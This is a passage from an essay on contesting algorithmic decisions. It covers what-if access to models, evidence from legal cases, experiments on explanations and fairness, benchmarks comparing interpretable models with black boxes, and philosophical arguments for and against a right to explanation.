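To prove that a data error mattered, the applicant needs to see her record and find out what the model would have decided with the correct data. She can find this out through what Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if access*, which lets her submit a limited number of alternative inputs and receive the model's output for each. She can then choose which changes to test instead of relying on the change the bank chooses to report in a counterfactual explanation.

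Huang and Grote make a similar proposal for a different reason. No program can determine in advance which counterfactual a person needs, because this depends on facts about her that may not be in the data. In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation given is that he is vegan. This is reasonable in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. To argue this, he has to know about diet, anaemia and his own condition.

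They therefore want people to be able to try several counterfactuals of their own, with help from case workers who know the field, the law and the model. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) also found that decision subjects want help understanding and contesting decisions.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a more detailed procedure in which a person could request access within 30 days of an adverse decision and run up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made it. In an invented example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would not have to hire her, but it would have to justify the difference on appeal. Stewart proposes that a change of outcome, or a shift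 of more than 15 percentile points, should require this justification.

Stewart expects most people to manage this without a lawyer, and suggests that standard sets of changes could cover the usual protected traits in 10 to 15 queries. That seems plausible for someone like Maria, who can guess that her age mattered, but less so for Yaojun, who would get more help from case workers than from extra queries.

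### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

Stewart also examined whether access to evidence is associated with success in real disputes. The study covers 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, of which 120 had been resolved. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a formal regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence about the system | Resolved cases | Successful |
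|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 109 | 101 (93%) |
| None | 11 | 1 (9%) |

The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. Among cases with access to evidence, the success rate was 94% whether the explanation was detailed or absent. In four cases, people received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four failed.

Some challenges failed even when the person had access. Six of these failures concerned online platforms, where Section 230, a US law, protected the companies from liability. Stewart concludes that to succeed, a person must obtain evidence and have a claim that the law recognises. Even then, the person needs somewhere to appeal, clear standards for judging the appeal, and a remedy if it succeeds.

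The large gap in success rates is weak evidence that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers may decline cases they cannot prove, courts may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong, and companies may settle when the evidence is damaging. Stewart also coded borderline cases as partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as no access if their claims remained general. Claimants with specific claims probably had stronger cases to begin with. One researcher did all the coding, only 11 cases without access had been resolved, and two of the study's tables differ slightly on how many cases failed. The results fit the view that explanations cannot replace evidence, but they do not show how many more people would succeed with access.

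### Do people notice wrong or unfair decisions?

An explanation helps a person contest a decision only if it lets them see what is wrong with the decision. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment with more than 160 online workers, which found that different styles of explanation are better at exposing different fairness problems. Later experiments also measured what people decided after seeing the explanations.

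Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. For some participants the model used gender directly, and for others it used the applicant's university, where a women's college could stand in for gender. Explanations helped participants notice the direct bias but not the indirect one. In both groups, participants who saw explanations accepted fewer women than those who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions. For the indirect bias, decisions became fairer when the researchers added disclosures about bias to the explanations.

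In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. An AI system gave a recommendation for each of the 14 biographies and was wrong on six. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, and 58.0% with explanations that highlighted gendered words. These differences could be due to chance. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time.

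Participants rejected more recommendations when the explanation highlighted words that suggested gender, but they did not become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Their errors fell more evenly on men and women, which is fairer but would not help an applicant find out whether the decision about her was wrong.

A newer experiment is somewhat more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues had 48 non-experts make parole decisions. When participants saw AI recommendations with a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, but only marginally fairer than when they saw the recommendations without the chart. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment tested how people respond to a warning about bias,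 not whether an explanation method can detect bias.

People may also choose not to see an explanation. Recruiting News Network describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers. Many declined to see explanations that could have revealed whether race or gender had influenced a risk rating, most often when their bonuses depended on repayment.

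The participants in these loan, biography and parole experiments judged other people's cases. A refused applicant knows her own history and has more reason to look closely, so she may be better at spotting a false record. But she usually sees only one decision, which makes a pattern of bias against women hard to recognise. Explanations may also make people more accepting of a system without helping them find its errors. In a survey experiment in France, Germany and Italy, Louafi found that adding a non-technical explanation modestly increased people's willingness to let such systems decide.

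### The costs to lenders and to privacy

To report predictive multiplicity, a lender must train many models that all meet its standards for accuracy and fairness. It must also pay case workers for the time they spend reviewing additional evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that these demands could be significant, but reply that a right to contest means little without the evidence needed to use it. They question whether a lender that cannot provide this evidence should automate the decision at all.

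With enough queries, someone could reconstruct the lender's model, which the lender may regard as a trade secret, or infer sensitive information from its outputs. Applicants could also learn which details to manipulate. Huang and Grote note that such gaming is easier for people who are already privileged, so it could widen inequalities. Methods that protect privacy require a limit on the number of queries, but a lower limit makes a person less likely to find the error in her case.

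Stewart considers 50 queries too few to map a complex model, and points out that fair-housing testing in the United States has operated since 1968 despite similar worries about gaming. The limit is a weaker safeguard if the model is as simple as the lender's two-trait rule, or if a thousand applicants pool their queries for a total of 50,000. Organisations could also cheat by making the system behave differently when it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and penalties to deter this.

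Some forms of access are much easier to provide than others. Huang and Grote observe that a bank can find input errors more easily by asking applicants to confirm their records than by generating counterfactuals. It can then rerun the model on the corrected data. This requires no additional models and reveals very little about the one in use, but it can give an applicant enough grounds to have a refusal reversed.

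## Does choosing an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Most of the difficulties described so far arise because the organisation uses a model that people cannot read. A lender with an interpretable model could show a refused applicant the rule itself. The usual objection is that the lender would then approve more people who default and refuse more who would have repaid.

### What exactly would be traded

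Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the models an organisation could use, $\mathcal{I}$ the ones among them that a particular audience can follow, and $L$ a model's expected error on the people it will decide about. The cost of interpretability is then

$$\text{cost} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{I}} L(g) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f).$$

The best interpretable model cannot be more accurate than the best model in the full set under consideration, $\mathcal{F}$, because $\mathcal{F}$ includes every interpretable model. The two can be equally accurate, however, and no organisation finds either one exactly. Organisations fit models to limited records, and a flexible model may learn accidental patterns in them, so the interpretable model an organisation ends up with can be more accurate than the flexible one.

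How much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the data and the task. A lender knows only whether the people it approved repaid, so a model's accuracy on past loans is weak evidence of how accurate it would be for the people the lender refused. The loss also depends on the audience. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, judge the relevance of an interpretation relative to the people who will use it. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, likewise treat opacity as differing between developers, experts in the field and end users. An applicant may find a model made of 40 curves useless even if it is clear to a data scientist.

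*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) points out that interpretability is also hard to quantify. People can count the inputs a linear model uses, but they have no common scale for comparing the interpretability of a short rule list with that of a set of curves.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that organisations should stop using black boxes with added explanations for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person relying on it does not know which cases those are. Even agreement on every output would not be enough, because an explanation can reach the same outputs from different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear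 and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

A black box also makes it harder to account for facts the model lacks. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who is unaware of this cannot adjust the score sensibly. Long forms also lead to typing errors. Rudin says COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, and if 1% of entries are wrong, independently of one another, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, said in 2018 that the risk score itself has only six inputs, which would reduce that figure to about 6%.

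These problems might be worth accepting if interpretable models were much less accurate. Rudin argues that they usually are not when the data is structured and the inputs are meaningful, such as income or number of past arrests. If such data is carefully prepared, logistic regression and short rule lists often perform about as well as neural networks and boosted trees. Rudin allows that some field might require a black box, but reports never having found such a field while working on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit.

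Interpretability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found in this project were sparse, though a team could also train a black box on the data once it had been corrected.

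### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

Semenova, Rudin and Parr give a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). They study the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. Disagreement among these models produces predictive multiplicity, but a large set is also more likely to include a model that people can read.

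The simplest version of the argument treats simple models as random draws from a larger, more complicated class. If a share $\rho$ of that class belongs to the Rashomon set, the probability that at least one of $m$ simple models belongs to it is

$$1 - (1-\rho)^m.$$

With $\rho = 1\%$ and 500 simple models, this is over 99%.

The simple models used in practice are not drawn at random, and all of them may miss a pattern that complicated models capture. Semenova and colleagues therefore also consider the case where every complicated model has a simple one close to it. An organisation cannot easily check whether this holds for its own data, but they suggest comparing several very different algorithms. If these reach about the same accuracy, the Rashomon set (the set of models with near-best accuracy) is probably large, and a search for a simple model is worthwhile, though it may still fail.

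Semenova and colleagues argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023) that an interpretable model is more likely to match a complicated one's accuracy when outcomes are noisy. For example, whether a borrower repays can depend on a later illness or job loss, which no model can predict from the application form. In such cases a complicated model gains less from its flexibility.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

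COMPAS is the best-known example. According to Rudin, it is no more accurate than a short list of rules produced by an algorithm called CORELS:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
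4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Dressel and Farid tested an even smaller set of inputs in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), using the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A logistic regression on age and number of previous convictions was right in 66.8% of cases, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS and 65.2% for a more flexible, nonlinear model with seven inputs.

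This is strong evidence that courts gained no accuracy from a secret tool. It is weaker evidence about machine learning in general, because each of these models misclassified about a third of the defendants, and when an outcome is this hard to predict, good and mediocre methods tend to be similarly accurate. Replacing COMPAS with the rule list could also change the prediction for many people.

### Asthma and pneumonia

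In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The best neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

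A separate system that learned readable rules from the same records produced a rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern, along with errors that nobody had spotted, so they chose logistic regression and gave up the extra accuracy.

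Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using records of 14,199 patients. They fitted an additive model, which adds up separate contributions from each input and from some pairs of inputs. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but here a doctor could see and remove the asthma term.

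Removing the term could lower the model's measured accuracy, because the test records come from the same hospitals and contain the same misleading pattern. A black box that kept the term would score higher on those records but be more dangerous to use. Accuracy on past data is therefore a poor measure when the model's decisions would change the treatment people receive.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

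Recent comparisons mostly represent interpretable models by the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a refined version of the additive model in the pneumonia study. Its score for a person with inputs $x_1,\dots,x_d$ is

$$\beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where the last sum covers a limited number of pairs. The lender can draw each $f_j$ as a curve and read off what an applicant's income contributed to her score. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes these contributions as exact explanations of individual predictions. They are exact as a description of the calculation, but a lender that reports only the main reasons for a refusal must still decide which income to treat as the baseline.

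*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selected 51 suitable datasets from 1,053 candidates and tested 16 kinds of model on them. The table shows the AUC for five tasks related to automated decisions. CatBoost is a leading method for boosted trees. TabICL is a foundation model for tables, meaning its developers trained it in advance on a great many other tables. It takes the lender's past cases as input and predicts new ones without further training.

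| Task | Linear | EBM | CatBoost | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (German Credit) | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.800 |
| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Serious late payment | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Whether a data scientist will change jobs | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.805 |

EBM is within 0.005 of the best model on four of the five tasks. The exception is German Credit, where the gap is 0.013, but that dataset has only 1,000 people and the results varied by about 0.02 between test samples. With default settings, EBM was ahead of CatBoost there by 0.001. On credit card defaults, the linear model, which is also interpretable, is 0.038 behind EBM, so picking the wrong interpretable model reduces accuracy far more than limiting the choice to interpretable models does.

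EBM does less well across all kinds of data. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the TabArena standings of October 2026 as Elo ratings, which are based on how often one method beats another. A method with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was, on average, than the listed method's.

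| Method | Type | Elo rating | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Interpretable | 949 | 34.6% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,389 | 16.9% |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1,626 | 11.7% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |

By these ratings, CatBoost should beat EBM on about 73% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat EBM on almost 99%. The ratings exaggerate the practical difference because a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1. In the error column, which is a better guide, EBM is fairly close to boosted trees, and both are well behind the newest foundation models.

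Foundation models overtook boosted trees only recently, and their lead is still growing. *TabTune* (2025) put it at typically 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. Rudin compared interpretable models with boosted trees and neural networks trained on the organisation's own data, and her conclusion has held up reasonably well for credit. The newest foundation models are stronger competitors, but an average over 51 datasets does not show whether they predict loan defaults any better, and TabICL's small lead in the first table suggests there may be little left to gain.

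In a large medical study, the interpretable model EBM performed almost as well as the best of nine other models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used 442,067 people's answers to an American health survey to identify those who had had a heart attack. EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, the best of the other models, TabICL, had 0.8440, and even logistic regression reached 0.8405.

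The choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of this survey reported an AUC of around 0.89, partly because they used a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan as inputs, both of which can be consequences of a heart attack. Removing these two inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, 50 times the gap between EBM and TabICL.

Some comparisons include only interpretable models, so they can help in choosing among those models but can't show how much accuracy is lost by not using a black box. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, predicted quantities best. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most decisions about people, EBM had only a slight lead and no stable ranking emerged, so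 a lender should try several methods. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) identifies EBM and a logistic regression built on very small decision trees as promising.

### Where a gap remains

Interpretable models lose the most accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. An additive model can represent the lender's rule of "high income or long residence" by giving one point for each trait and approving anyone with at least one point. But an additive model that only allows interactions between pairs of inputs cannot represent a pattern that appears only when four or five inputs combine.

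This may explain why EBM does worse at predicting physical quantities. In Erickson and colleagues' tests, its typical error was 47% higher than CatBoost's for the noise made by an aircraft wing section and 25% higher for a property of protein structures, but slightly lower for healthcare expenses. EBM can also do worse on data about people. At predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, it had an AUC of 0.807, compared with 0.843 for CatBoost.

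With a very large number of inputs, a model like EBM may stay accurate but is no longer interpretable in any useful sense, because nobody can follow a thousand curves. Two of the TabArena datasets each use more than 1,000 inputs to describe chemical compounds. EBM's error was 11% higher than CatBoost's on one and about the same on the other, so the number of inputs does not by itself determine the loss of accuracy.

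An image model's inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision but argues that developers can build some interpretability into the network. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, trained networks that identify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. This reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. A person can see which parts the network matched, but how it calculates their similarity is still opaque.

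The same limitation applies to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026), which tries to make foundation models for tabular data easier to inspect. It replaces their final layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified models performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A lender could list the past borrowers who counted most towards a refusal, but the earlier layers, which determine the weights, remain opaque.

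Interpretable models may be unable to match the accuracy of black boxes on text. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) replies to Rudin that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, and that in many fields organisations can no longer choose between an interpretable model and a black box. This is true of reading a letter or a medical report, but the argument is less convincing for the decision that follows.

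Leonelli proposes using separate systems to read a benefit claim and to decide it. A language model extracts facts such as income and residency from the claim. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, then works out whether the person is eligible. Experts can inspect the network in advance, and a claimant can challenge a particular link in it. Leonelli acknowledges that reliably turning text into the network's variables remains an unsolved problem. An extraction error could still lead to a wrong refusal, but the claimant would at least see the false fact.

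### Labour, size and overlooked errors

Interpretable models can take more work to build. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. People who know the field must also choose meaningful inputs and examine the results, as in the electricity project. A foundation model needs no training on the lender's data, so the difference in effort is larger now than when Rudin wrote.

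An interpretable model can be much faster to run. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' study, the interpretable EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. Rudin suspects that commercial interests discourage simple models, since a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to do so for a rule simple enough to fit on a card.

A model can belong to an interpretable class and still be too large to follow. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six successive splits because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Even six successive splits allow 64 endpoints, which an auditor would struggle to grasp as a whole.

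Size also makes a model harder to correct. At the threshold that Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose, EBM's detection rate for heart attacks was 12.8 percentage points lower in women than in men. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other inputs carried much of the same information. Also adjusting the baseline score for each sex reduced it to 1.0 point. However, setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well for both EBM and the opaque XGBoost model, so narrowing the gap did not require an interpretable model.

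Seeing how a model works can also make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight inputs. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the inputs and the result.

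People who could see how the two-input model worked were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely. People who could see how a model worked were also less able to notice and correct large errors on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This is a serious objection to giving loan officers a transparent model and expecting them to catch its mistakes one case at a time. It is consistent with the pneumonia example, where experts studied the whole model before anyone used it and could compare a suspicious term with their medical knowledge. The participants in the apartment study were members of the public judging one apartment after another. An organisation may benefit more from having specialists review an interpretable model before deployment than from displaying it beside every decision.

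### Measuring the cost in one's own case

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) complains that most people who use machine learning never even attempt to build an interpretable model. An organisation in that position has no basis for claiming that it needs an opaque one. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' design suggests how a lender could find out:

1. Before fitting any model, choose a measure of accuracy and the largest loss that would be acceptable.
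2. Name the people who must be able to follow the model, and check that they can, for instance by asking them to work out its answer for new cases.
3. Remove inputs that are consequences of the outcome or would not be available at the time of the decision.
4. Give interpretable and opaque models the same data and the same effort in tuning. Rudin objects to comparisons between a decision tree method from 1984 and a neural network from 2018.
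5. Test the models on the same later cases, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between them.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues set the acceptable loss at 0.005 of AUC. Suppose the lender does the same. If the interval for its loss runs from −0.001 to 0.004, the interpretable model is good enough by the lender's own standard. If the interval runs from 0.006 to 0.012, the loss is larger than the lender will accept. An interval from 0.001 to 0.009 does not show whether the loss is acceptable, so the lender needs more data. Reporting that the difference was statistically insignificant is not enough, because a small test often fails to detect a real difference.

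The acceptable loss of accuracy should depend on the cost of errors, which AUC does not measure. Suppose an opaque model and an interpretable model each approve 80,000 of the same 100,000 applicants, and 3,200 of the opaque model's borrowers default, compared with 3,280 of the interpretable model's. At £5,000 per default, the interpretable model costs the lender £400,000 more, which the lender can compare with what that model would save on producing explanations and handling appeals. This comparison does not settle whether a financial gain could morally justify using an opaque model.

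The lender has no repayment records for people it refused, and better modelling cannot fill that gap. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the models would reject and see how many repay. This costs money, but it tests the models on the people most affected by their errors.

The lender would also have to repeat the comparison from time to time. Kumo-Tabular led the October 2026 standings, but *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that a new version of a rival, LimiX-2, had overtaken it by November. Interpretable methods are improving too, so an accuracy gap measured when the lender bought its model may be out of date by the time an applicant challenges a decision.

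## Is an explanation owed, or is tested performance enough?

Suppose the lender makes this comparison and finds that its opaque model is clearly more accurate than any interpretable one. Whether it may use the model then depends partly on what it owes the people it refuses. Some philosophers think it owes them an explanation, while others think it only has to show that the model works.

The answer may depend on the kind of decision. Consider three cases. A hospital's diagnostic tool reads a scan and reports that the patient probably has cancer. A bank's model refuses an applicant a loan. A welfare agency's software flags a claimant for possible fraud. (What the law requires in such cases is a separate question.)

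### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit burdens them, so it needs a justification. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to put their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected.
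2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost of providing them is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject the requirement.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

One might doubt the third premise, because evidence of wrongdoing is sometimes enough. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after personality tests, learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on this score. Vredenburgh replies that someone whose father was not a lawyer would probably not have known what the score meant or that it was objectionable. Similarly, a person rejected over her credit score can object effectively only if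 she learns that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, which it may not be.

Vredenburgh has two kinds of explanation in mind. One states the rules and the main reasons for them. The other tells people what generally brings about the result the rules reward, such as what helps borrowers repay. Neither consists of LIME or SHAP values or describes how the model processed a particular application. People should also have free access to experts, since most could not use an explanation without help. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

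The fourth premise is the weakest. Vredenburgh suggests that an organisation can keep its complex model and explain it with simpler rules, which explanation methods can easily supply. The disagreements between these methods, and the theorems about what attributions do not determine, make this doubtful. But a bank does not need SHAP to state its lending criteria or its reason for considering length of residence, so this objection leaves much of the right to explanation intact. Vredenburgh also accepts that the right rules out opaque models altogether when the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or concerns an entitlement, and people cannot learn how to comply with the rules.

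The argument fits the welfare case well. An Australian system estimated claimants' fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, and sent debt notices to those whose benefits then looked too high. Suppose a seasonal worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the system calculates that the agency overpaid her. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning how the software had handled their own files.

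It also fits the loan, although Vredenburgh thinks a personalised explanation matters less where banks must use several different scoring models. It fits the diagnostic tool least, because a patient cannot change whether she has a tumour by arguing her case or adapting her behaviour to a diagnostic threshold. She would need an explanation more if the hospital used the score to ration treatment. But *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites Chan's argument that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis in order to respect a patient's autonomy.

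### The argument from public power

The philosopher Seth Lazar starts from the power of those who govern rather than the interests of each person they decide about. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, summarises Lazar's premise as a publicity requirement: the people who authorise the use of power must be able to determine whether it is legitimate and has proper authority. Buijsman points out that, on this view, those who govern with a system too opaque to allow this fail the requirement even if the system produces the best possible outcomes.

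This argument applies directly to the welfare agency, which acts in the public's name and can take away someone's income. An ordinary bank does not govern its customers in the same sense, though a company whose scores determine access to credit at every bank comes closer. In a public hospital, the argument seems to apply more to the decision to adopt the diagnostic tool and the rules for using it than to the reading of each scan.

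### The argument from tested performance

Alex London argued in 2019, using examples from medicine, that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. A hospital that chose a less accurate tool because doctors could understand how it worked would miss diagnoses it could have made.

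Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a related view called computational reliabilism. They argue that a doctor is justified in trusting a program's output, such as a recommended dose of chemotherapy, if the program is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Reliability depends on sound methods and expert knowledge as well as high test scores. As Buijsman explains, a program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it scored well, because experts do not regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality.

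In reply, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) distinguish epistemic from normative justification in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. A doctor may have good reason to believe that a treatment would work and still have no right to impose it on a patient who refuses.

The performance argument is most convincing for the diagnostic tool, because biopsies can show whether it was right and the patient and the hospital both want a correct answer. The hospital still has to test the tool in the way it will use it, as the pneumonia example shows. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. If they avoid the more accurate tool, it will not help many patients.

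The argument is weaker for the loan. The bank measures success by its own aim of avoiding defaults, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An applicant can also accept that the model is usually right and still ask whether it was right about her.

The welfare flag shows how little a high accuracy figure may justify. Suppose 1% of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, and the software flags 90% of them along with 5% of the honest claimants. It classifies about 95% of people correctly, but about 85% of its flags are wrong, because it flags 4,950 honest people and only 900 who are committing fraud. A flag might justify a closer look at someone's file, but not stopping their benefits.

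Buijsman raises a further objection, which even people who care only about outcomes should accept. High-stakes decisions usually involve a person who reads the system's output, and a more accurate system does not always lead to better decisions. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, professional recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

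This shows that an organisation should test its staff and software together, but not yet that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that feature attributions and counterfactuals have brought little or no improvement in such experiments, though explanations designed to make the output easier to check have helped in a few. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, however, argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI.

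Buijsman proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system. A radiologist could use a tool to find a suspicious area and then describe what she sees there. A welfare officer could use a flag to choose which file to read, but would have to establish any overpayment from the claimant's pay records. The proposal seems harder to apply to a bank whose model makes the whole decision.

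### Arguments against a general right

Taylor agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. It is unclear whether anyone can reliably identify which factors made a difference in a complex system. Even if they can, people often need to know the reason behind a factor, and software has no reasons of its own to give. If a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long loan history, the bank might value that history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or the model might use it only because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably less fair. Providing all these explanations would also mean scrutinising institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised bank managers.

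Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, whatever the reasons behind it.

The bank chose the model's inputs and target and can be asked to defend them, so the objection about reasons is less serious than it looks. Taylor replies that companies often keep such reasons secret, but a right to explanation would challenge that practice. Judging outcomes is a good way to find unfair patterns, but the mortgage applicant cannot learn from it whether the bank made a mistake in her case. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve all the purposes of explanation.

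Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation. An explanation useful for self-advocacy must be reliably true, and people must be able to check it independently. These demands conflict with accuracy when the decision-maker must discover the criteria instead of stating them in advance, so requiring detailed explanations would make those decisions worse. Where organisations owe such explanations, Cordasco and Véliz base the duty on legality, fairness and trust.

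This objection applies to the loan, since a bank learns from experience which traits predict repayment. It is much weaker for a welfare agency deciding whether someone was overpaid, because the law sets the criteria for receiving benefits.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further and deny that there is a right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. They accept that explanations are sometimes important, but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

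A conditional duty avoids some of these difficulties. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, suggest that society expects an explanation when three conditions hold:

- The decision affects someone other than the person making it.
- It would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, for instance because someone could correct it or pay compensation.
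- There is some reason to suspect a mistake.

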